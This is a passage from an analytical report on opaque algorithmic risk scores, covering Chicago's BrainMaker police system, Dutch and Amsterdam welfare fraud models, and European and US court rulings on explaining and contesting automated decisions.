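The police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, called the program Orwellian. The union's president, William Nolan, said that if the software was so good, the detectives should have it to solve all their murders. The union had also opposed the department's previous system because it depended on subjective judgement. The department answered that a flag would lead only to an offer of help, not to discipline, and that an officer who refused the help would face no consequences.

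That promise made a flag less serious, but an officer still could not dispute the reasons for it, because Internal Affairs got only a list of names. He could not learn whether his sick leave, his race or some combination had put him on the list. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2019) argues that a flag would not have been sufficient legal grounds for acting against an officer, because the department would have had to cite something specific that the officer did.

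Examining the network would resolve little today, because the lists are missing. The head of Internal Affairs disclosed in a deposition that BrainMaker had produced quarterly reports from the beginning of 1995 to mid-1996. Lawyers for people who accused the police of abuse claimed that a sergeant deleted the lists after the lawyers began asking for them. A list might have helped them show that the department knew an officer was a risk. Human Rights Watch could not establish what, if anything, the department had done about the officers in the reports.

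California Scientific says the department apparently dropped the system because it was controversial. But the department's general counsel told Human Rights Watch that the department had been unable to implement it, and in late 1997 officials were considering another attempt, working closely with the union.

Later research suggests that the promise of no discipline was sensible. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, used Chicago records from 2010 to 2018 to predict misconduct over the following two years. The 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit on-duty misconduct. But the average was only 1.9%, which puts the figure for the top 1% at about 13%. A department that punished officers for their scores would mostly be punishing people with no proven misconduct in those two years. (The true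 rate may well be higher, because investigators upheld only 3.1% of complaints about on-duty conduct.)

Stoddard and colleagues also found that a count of an officer's complaints over the past two years captured much of the predictive signal. An officer could check that count and dispute individual complaints, which he could not do with BrainMaker's output. He might fairly object to the use of unproven complaints, but they do carry information. In the 1990s, seven indicted officers from one Chicago district had drawn 93 complaints between them, of which investigators had upheld two.

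A rule that is easy to understand can still be inaccurate. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina flagged officers whose complaints or uses of force passed fixed limits that experts had set by intuition. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021), these limits were only slightly better than chance at telling high-risk officers from low-risk ones. A machine-learning system raised the share of high-risk officers correctly identified by 75% and cut wrong flags by 22%.

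Chicago still has no working replacement for BrainMaker. WTTW News' *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026) reports that the city scrapped a system from the University of Chicago and hired a company to build another, due by the end of June 2027. The new system will flag staff who pass set limits for complaints and poor attendance. The police department expects to flag about 4% of its 12,312 employees a year and promises not to use the system for discipline. When WTTW News asked how the city had chosen the company, the procurement department said it had no records of the process.

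### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model to estimate which applications for childcare benefits contained errors. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that training produced a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, caseworkers checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

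This system was a points table, so the tax authority could have told anyone which indicators had raised an application's score, but it did not tell even its own staff. The authority said that the caseworker "does not know why the system selects a case".

One indicator was whether the parent applying had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, one value of this indicator was worth 8 points and the other −1. The values are not labelled, but the director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. Applications with a missing or unknown nationality also got 8 points.

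Parents who are not Dutch generally need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but the model had no indicator for this. It used nationality as a warning sign, with no test of whether nationality affected a parent's entitlement. The tax authority stopped using the nationality indicator in October 2018, saying that it no longer helped to predict errors.

Missing records hampered the regulator as well. The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but it had not documented any training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm only the later period. In a separate search for organised fraud, an employee had requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality. He later deleted the queries, citing privacy rules, and one result survived only because a colleague found it in his own files. The authority had also told the regulator that it no longer held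 the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, but inspectors then saw them displayed in the system.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority suspended the parents' benefits and asked for more evidence. Parents who tried to find out what was missing or wrong often got no answer. A missing signature or a late payment towards the childcare fees was enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received. If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the authority also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. Understanding that simple rule would not have helped a parent who did not know what she was accused of doing.

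Parents and caseworkers could not see how the Dutch tax authority's model worked, but the authority itself could have read it at any time. The regulator obtained eight scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019, which list the indicators and the points for each. The main obstacle to accountability was therefore secrecy, followed by missing records for the early years. Amnesty International instead calls the model a black box and argues that its self-learning algorithm obstructed accountability.

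It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the model, because staff sometimes selected people by nationality without it. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A later inquiry, summarised by BTW Media, placed the scandal in a longer history of increasingly strict fraud policy and failures by the government, parliament and the courts. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for keeping records of dual nationality that it should have deleted, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

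### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam's model was much harder to interpret. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version from 2020 and 2021. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, spoken languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. PS News (2023) reports that the model was trained on 12,707 past investigations.

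The model gave officials a ranked list. A recipient called in for an interview could not tell whether the model had picked her, because the city also chose people at random and by theme. Outside auditors raised this problem in 2021, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, and the city paused the model that year.

The journalists tested how the model treated different people without trying to interpret up to 4,500 questions. They made two copies of the training data, changed one fact for everybody, ran both copies through the model and compared how many people landed in the high-risk group. Huang and Grote want to offer individuals the same what-if test, which would work equally well on a neural network.

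| Change to everyone's record | How much more likely a flag became |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | more than 5 times |

Changing one fact at a time also separated that fact's effect from the effects of related facts. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed the data to give everyone one child and left everything else the same, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

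Some of the model's data was poor. The model stored each person's language as one of 265 codes, and many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. Those people were over-represented in the high-risk group. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

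The model was not very accurate either. In its own evaluation, the city found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or accidental, in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" means 50% more hits, about 32% of flagged people had broken a rule, and the other 68% were investigated despite having broken none.

Rotterdam had written a program to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the program. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal tests found bias it could not remove. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned of the risk in *gekleurde technologie* (2021). According to a government answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), that audit also found that the city needed to keep better records of how it had vetted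 the inputs.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found such biases before launch by examining the model's categories. That is probably true of the language inputs, which anyone could have spotted on a list. But a list of inputs would not have shown which way sex moved the scores, or by how much. For that, somebody had to run the model.

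All three obstacles were present in Rotterdam. Nobody could follow a score through the model's 500 decision trees, the city did not tell people that the model had selected them, and its records were incomplete. The model's complexity was the easiest obstacle to get around, since the journalists had most of their answers once they could run the model. They took nearly two years to get everything they needed.

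### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to select new welfare applications for closer review. An article on the Pulitzer Center's website says the aim was to protect vulnerable people, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the model had 15 features, none of which explicitly stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

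The city was also much more open than Rotterdam had been. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, says that the tool showed which data had led to each label. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Applicants could look up the kinds of data the model used, but the entry lists only broad categories such as "information about income" and gives no weights.

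Before using the model on real decisions, the city ran it on past applications and had experts investigate the ones it flagged. The figures for the original model show why people can disagree about whether it was fair:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
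| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the third row and on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

Equalising one row does not equalise the others. The second row is the fourth row multiplied by the share of applicants who needed no investigation. In these figures that share is about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch figure in the second row down to the Dutch one, 13.7%. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a chance of

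$$\frac{0.137}{0.403} \approx 0.34$$

of being flagged, compared with 0.26 for a Dutch applicant. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably care most about this figure.

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not needed investigation. In tests, this removed most of the difference in wrong flags between the two groups. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

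The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications in a pilot from June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the register). The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its earlier bias. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the system. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining biases, though the model had also failed at its main task of reducing investigations.

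The rise in investigations has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas staff had been flagging only about 7% of applications. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If the true share in the population is $\pi$ and half of the training cases are positive, a score $s$ corresponds to odds of

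$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $s = 0.56$ and $\pi = 0.07$, the odds are about 0.096, or a probability of 9%. This estimate is rough, because 7% is the share that staff flagged, which may differ from the share that deserved to be flagged. Still, it suggests that the threshold was far too low. Rotterdam's training data were also unbalanced, but the city picked people from the top of a ranking, so inflated scores did not increase the number of investigations.

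A higher threshold would not have explained the reversed bias. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since the pilot was short. The labels were another weakness because, as the city admitted, they depended on subjective interpretation. Under the old process, staff had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. The model completely replaced that process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

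Smart Check is good evidence that a readable model can still be unfair. Suppose a city flags everyone who has moved house in the past year, and one application in ten contains an error, whoever submits it. If 40% of one group has moved and 20% of another, the rule wrongly flags 36% of the first group and 18% of the second. To find this difference, someone needs to know how often each group moves and how many of the flags were wrong, and neither can be learned from reading the rule.

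Readability probably helped with individual cases, because an employee who saw that an applicant's recorded assets had raised the score could check that record. The city found the group differences by counting outcomes, which it could also have done with a neural network. The register entry still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that Smart Check treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

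### What audits can establish and what individuals can

No welfare recipient in Rotterdam could have worked out from her own file that the model scored women higher. Lighthouse Reports could, because it scored the same records twice. With everyone recorded as a woman, 11.3% of people passed the high-risk threshold, and with everyone recorded as a man, 9.0% did. Among those whom the model flagged as women, the share it would not have flagged as men is therefore at least

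$$\frac{11.3 - 9.0}{11.3} \approx 0.20,$$

or one in five. This figure cannot tell a particular woman whether she is one of them. The city could have told her by running her own record again with only her sex changed.

An audit also depends on what an institution will release. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of agencies, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access. Even Rotterdam refused to hand over the training data, then accidentally left it in the code of a web page containing charts. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose far less.

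The journalists did not learn which people in the Rotterdam data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. In Amsterdam, they got those outcomes only as totals from tests the city ran for them. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so outsiders cannot check some of the figures themselves. Both audits also covered only particular versions of a model. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so someone flagged in 2018 cannot assume that the tests of the later version apply to her.

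An individual can prove facts that no test of a model would uncover. A Dutch parent might have a copy of the contract with the signature that the tax authority said was missing, and she knows what she asked the authority and whether it answered. In 2017, a year before the scandal became widely known, the Dutch National Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families. In Chicago, the quarterly BrainMaker reports became known because lawyers for individual plaintiffs could question the head of Internal Affairs.

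Winning an individual case may reveal nothing about the model, because a flag only starts an investigation. If the investigators find undeclared income, the city can cut the benefit for that reason, even if the selection was biased. If they find nothing, the recipient keeps her benefit and has no decision to appeal, even though the model may have picked her because of her sex or her poor Dutch.

NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination has called for a temporary stop to data-driven fraud profiling until the government puts safeguards in place. One of its reasons was that people often do not know that the government is profiling them, or by what criteria.

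## Court and regulator decisions on challenged scores

Courts and regulators have ordered companies to explain their scores, fined one company hundreds of millions of euros for letting software decide alone, and sent cases back because nobody had established that a score caused any harm. The successful challenges rested on things an outsider can prove more easily than an error in the score, such as the absence of a human decision or a company's refusal to say how it used someone's data. None of the best-known decisions went to a person who had proved that a model got their risk wrong.

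Most of the European cases depend on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. If an official genuinely decides, the person can still get a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, but courts in Germany and Austria do not give them this right to an explanation.

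### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. One case that reached the EU Court of Justice began when a lender refused a woman a loan. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness*, she asked SCHUFA to delete an entry and give her access to her data, but received only her score and general information about the calculation. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

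The court closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023), scoring is therefore lawful only under certain conditions. The ruling rested on the lack of human involvement, and the woman did not have to show that her score was wrong. On the same day, the court ruled that credit bureaus had been keeping records of people's debt relief for too long. People can win that kind of case without knowing anything about the scoring formula, because the entry should not be in the file.

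The ruling probably applies to some arrangements that banks describe as having a human in the loop, including those where an employee only explains the decision to customers.

A person must still show that a decision took place. In April 2019, a mail-order company in Austria looked up a man's credit score. Two years later, he asked the credit bureau that had supplied it for an explanation. The data protection authority ruled in his favour, and so did a court, which reasoned that such scores play a decisive part in whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone took a particular decision about him based on the score, and the mere possibility was not enough.

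The man lost five years after his first request, on facts the lower court had failed to establish. The requirement is reasonable for people who only want to know how a bureau rates them, but it is hard on people who never learn of a decision. A web shop can respond to a low score by leaving "pay by invoice" off its payment options, and the customer may assume the shop doesn't offer it.

Uber's drivers, by contrast, noticed when the app locked them out. In October 2026, the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that complaints from 171 French drivers had led to the fine. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed them if low ratings persisted. The Dutch authority found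 that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

The drivers didn't have to prove that they were honest or that their ratings were unfair, which made the complaint much easier to bring. But a fine doesn't clear them of fraud or pay them for the weeks they couldn't work.

This standard applies regardless of the model's design. A company that runs a neural network can meet it by having people make the decisions, as long as they have the authority and information to disagree with the score. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for drivers in an earlier case against Uber because the human review had been little more than symbolic. The same criticism would apply to a clerk who sees only an amber square and confirms every refusal. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County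 would be in a stronger position, since they had heard the original phone call and regularly overruled the score.

### What a company has to explain

Once a decision counts as automated, the company has to explain it. In the leading case, described in the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court held in a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information. The customer still had no explanation, because the court that had to enforce the ruling did not know what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over.

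On 27 February 2025, the EU court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because she cannot be expected to understand it.

A network's operator can meet part of this standard very well. It doesn't have to publish its weights, and it can run the network again with changed data to say exactly how the result would have differed. For Dana and the two-unit network, a complete answer fits in one sentence: she would have been approved if the missed payment, the address change, or both had been absent. With Nubank's 291 named features, a complete list of such changes would be far too long to read. The bank would have to choose a few, and it could choose the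 ones least likely to help a complaint.

The other part, describing how the company used the data, is harder. A LIME explanation only approximates the network, so it arguably doesn't describe the procedure the bank applied. An operator that used SHAP would need to name the comparison group and should probably add some exact re-runs. None of these cases is known to have involved a neural network, so it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

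One German court has come close to ordering such re-runs. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth told SCHUFA to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The order leaves the company little choice over what to show. It works best for facts that can be absent, like a missed payment. There is no obvious way to calculate a score "without" someone's income, because zero income is also a fact about a person. Removing one item at a time would also miss any penalty that either of two facts can trigger alone, because the remaining fact would still trigger it.

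### The trade-secret defence

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA's score formula, its weights and the way it formed comparison groups were trade secrets. For years, this gave SCHUFA strong grounds for refusing requests to explain its scores. Blasek (2025) argues that the ruling legally made scoring a black box, and that people could not effectively use their right to contest decisions.

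That description fits SCHUFA's scoring better than it would a neural network. Blasek gives logistic regression as an example of the methods German law accepted, and an expert could interpret a regression if the company disclosed it.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, but it no longer decides whether that objection succeeds. It must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exclude explanations every time a trade secret is at stake.

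A network's operator probably has more to keep secret than SCHUFA but less reason to refuse one applicant an explanation, because telling Dana that she would have scored 0.12 without the missed payment reveals almost nothing about the model's 330 million weights. The operator has a stronger case for refusing thousands of queries, which somebody could use to copy the model, and a stronger case still for withholding the training data, which contain other customers' histories. A judge who received the weights in confidence would need an expert to run the model, because reading the weights would not show whether the bank's explanation was accurate.

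### Germany's judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice dealt with SCHUFA again on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the main case. In 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. His "base score" was 20.22%. SCHUFA presents this figure as the chance that he will meet his payment obligations. The Bayreuth Regional Court described it more precisely as the share of obligations met by a group of people like him. His scores for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they differed.

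The claimant asked how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. A court in Chemnitz rejected this part of his claim, and an appeal court in Dresden partly accepted it. The Federal Court of Justice then set aside the Dresden judgment and three similar ones, and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA won the appeals, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the written reasons were much less favourable to the company than the result.

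The court in Dresden had thought it irrelevant whether the score affected the claimants. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and held that SCHUFA owes an explanation only if another company relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. This requirement was a problem for the claimants, as it had been for the man in Austria, who lost because of it.

But the Federal Court of Justice also made it much easier to prove that a score was the main reason for a decision. OLG Nürnberg (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court, had put the burden on the scored person and reasoned that SCHUFA need not help, since the bureau can't see how a bank decides either. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the stricter tests that Nuremberg and five other appeal courts had used. A person now has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company, or one connected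 to it, made an unfavourable decision around that time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason, and SCHUFA must cast doubt on this.

Hubrig (2026) calls this presumption the "lightning and thunder" rule in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. The timing is rather weak evidence that a score led to a refusal. If a bank requests a score for all of its 1,000 applicants and refuses 200, all 200 refusals follow soon after a score, including any based purely on income. The better argument for the presumption is that the applicant has no way to find out whether the score mattered, while SCHUFA can at least ask the bank, which is its customer.

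A law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's federal gazette, requires banks to check a borrower's creditworthiness thoroughly before lending, document the procedures and information behind the check, and keep the records, so the bank should have records to show. SCHUFA's side had argued that banks' duty to make their own assessment counts against the presumption. The court replied that the duty doesn't establish how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. The bank's records might show how much weight it gave.

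For cases in which the score did decide, the court sorted the man's requests and SCHUFA's objections roughly as follows:

| Information | Does SCHUFA owe it under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| The criteria it used to rate each type of data | yes |
| How it weighed the types of data against each other | yes |
| An explanation of obvious puzzles, such as very different scores | yes |
| The full formula, or every step of the calculation | no |
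| The criteria that influence the score "most strongly" | too vague to order in those words |
| How scientifically sound the score is | no |
| How it calculated the base score | not if SCHUFA shows that score only to the person |

SCHUFA could not refuse the first three just by calling its method a secret.

The second row is the hardest to satisfy with a neural network. In the two-unit network, the effect of an address change depends on the person's payment history, so the operator cannot state one weight for it that holds for everyone. The operator can give a weight for one person against one comparison group. A network would pass if the court wanted only that, but not if it wanted the general rule by which the company weighs missed payments against address changes, because no such rule exists.

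Networks would do better on the third row. To explain why a man scored 2.13% one month and 22.43% another, the operator could swap the changed facts between the two versions of his record, one at a time and in combination. If four facts had changed, 16 runs would cover every combination. The operator would need to have kept both records and, if it had retrained the network in between, both versions of the model.

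Research on predictive multiplicity suggests asking how many equally good models would have approved the same applicant. The answer might be the most valuable evidence against a network. But a court could easily treat this as a question about whether the model is scientifically sound, and, as the sixth row shows, the judgment gives her no right under the GDPR to an answer to that kind of question.

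Hubrig's main objection is that people get an explanation only after the harm, when the bank has already refused the loan or the landlord has let the flat to someone else. A wrong entry may have been in the file for years by then, although people can request a copy of their data at any time and check it. A few weeks before the judgments, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts had mostly not changed their practice despite the EU rulings. The presumption addresses part of that complaint. Janal also points to France, where private bureaus may not collect any data about consumers.

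### What section 37a adds

The new Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives people some of what the Federal Court of Justice said the GDPR does not. It took effect on 20 November 2026 (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026). Under certain conditions, it allows companies to base solely automated decisions on scores that predict someone's behaviour, if the decision is about a contract with that person, and on credit bureaus' scores of whether someone can and will pay. The Bundestag committee report that recommended the section, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains its wording.

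| Condition | Could a neural network's operator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Don't use age, sex, name, address data, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health | Yes, by removing the inputs, but a network that reads bank transactions would lose its main source |
| Show by a recognised statistical method that the data used matter for the prediction | Probably, by testing the network without them |
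| On request, tell the person which of her data and which criteria went into the score | Yes for named features, hardly for a list of 1,024 numbers without names |
| Tell her the relative weight of the categories and of the criteria that influence the score most | Only for a stated comparison group |
| Tell her what her particular score means | Yes, for example how many people with that score went on to pay |
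| List her scores and who received them, and keep the necessary information for a year | Yes |
| Let her contest the decision, give her view and have a person decide | Yes, if that person can overrule the score |

The fourth and fifth conditions use almost the same words that the court had found too vague or outside the GDPR. The statute now entitles people to that information, but a court may still want a claimant to specify her request before it orders a company to comply.

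The first condition would affect networks most. Nubank's and Revolut's models are built to use the flow of money through an account, and a German bank could not use such a score under section 37a. It could try one of the GDPR's other exceptions, such as explicit consent, because the new section does not change them. Older SCHUFA scores would also have a problem because, according to Rijo, their data included people's dates of birth, their gender and the number of addresses they had used.

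Even after an input is removed, a network can still infer some of the same information from the others. It can infer much about someone's age, for example, from the length of their credit history. The ban on using sex as an input may also preserve errors like the one Coots and colleagues found in their audit, where women paid too much for their level of risk.

It is less clear who can use the new right to information. The section doesn't say that a company must have refused the person first, which might answer Hubrig's objection. But the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, interprets the section as applying directly only to automated decisions. If an official decides, the authorities still want companies to consider the list of banned data when justifying their use of a score. This protects people less, because companies then weigh the list against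 their own interests.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, would help more of the people Article 22 does not cover. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision seriously affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an official makes the final decision, so Dana could use it if a clerk had looked at her file. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

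A network's operator could probably meet this standard. The statement "We refuse applicants above 0.08, the network gave you 0.09, and the clerk had no other information" explains the system's role quite well, and a court might accept a few main factors as the elements of the decision. The article does not clearly require the operator to explain how the network combined the facts.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scores. Lawmakers originally set it to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties for high-risk systems. But according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), credit scoring counts as high-risk only from December 2027. A bank could argue that a right tied to high-risk systems does not apply to credit scores until then, so an applicant in December 2026 would be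 unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

The Act's entry for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The banks in the ECB's workshops used neural networks mainly for this, so a customer whose account was blocked by a neural network might have weaker rights under Article 86 than one refused a loan on the basis of a simple points table.

### Self-learning systems and the right to a remedy

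The EU court's strongest objection to opaque models comes from a case about air passengers. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul a law under which the authorities collect passengers' booking data and use it to screen passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The case reached the EU court because the Belgian law implemented an EU directive. In June 2022 the EU court upheld the directive but limited how governments may use it.

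The directive lets authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned, in paragraph 195, that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program picked out a passenger. The passenger might then lose his right to an effective remedy in court, particularly if he wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, when officials reviewed the people the automated checks had picked out, at least five in six turned out to be false matches.

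Most profiling networks would satisfy paragraph 194, because their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use. If staff test and approve each version, nothing changes without review. Paragraph 195 is harder to satisfy, since freezing the weights doesn't make them easier to understand. A government could answer that it can test for discrimination in a passenger's case by re-running the network with one fact changed, such as his nationality. This addresses the court's particular concern better than a general account of the model would, but it doesn't explain the match.

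The ruling interprets one directive about police screening, and courts have not extended it to bank loans. But its argument about remedies rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so someone challenging a welfare or tax profile could reasonably make the same argument.

### The American duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons, whether software or a loan officer made the decision, and it has no exception for complicated models. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender can't avoid this duty by claiming that its algorithm is too complex to explain. A year later it added that vague labels may not be specific enough. For example, "purchasing history" would probably not suffice if a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from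 the statute and its regulation.

A lender whose network uses named features can comply by listing the main factors. Compliance is harder when the network takes raw transactions as input, because the lender would have to translate unnamed numbers into something like "several cash withdrawals shortly before payday" and show that this lowered the score.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps people correct wrong data. If a lender refuses someone on the basis of a credit bureau's score, it must tell her the score and the key factors that hurt it. She can then dispute an entry in her file, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. Nobody needs to understand the model for this process to work, but it doesn't cover patterns that a bank's network found in the bank's own records.

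Discrimination claims have become harder to pursue at the federal level. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others. A network's errors would usually be challenged in such cases, because its operator rarely intends to discriminate.

States can add their own rights. Under rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025, businesses have until 1 January 2027 to start letting people ask how automated technology reached certain important decisions about them. But California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank holds about its customers, so Dana would gain little from these rules.

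### Two challenges to secret scores

American courts have also considered whether the Constitution lets public bodies use scores that people can't check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing after a Wisconsin judge who had seen a COMPAS report rating him a high risk sentenced him to six years in prison. He argued that the developer's secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

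The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of Loomis's arguments. It thought that he could compare his answers on the COMPAS questionnaire with the facts, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that using sex made the scores more accurate. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

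A neural network could easily meet the *Loomis* standard, which suggests that the standard requires very little. A defendant who finds a wrong answer can point it out, but unless the score is recalculated with the correct answer, neither he nor the judge can tell whether the error moved him from medium risk to high. The warning to judges advises caution but doesn't indicate whether the score might be too high or too low.

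Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. Several teachers and their union sued. In May 2017, a federal judge threw out most of their claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. But the judge let them go to trial on one claim, that the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. Their expert had been unable to reproduce the scores with the access SAS allowed.

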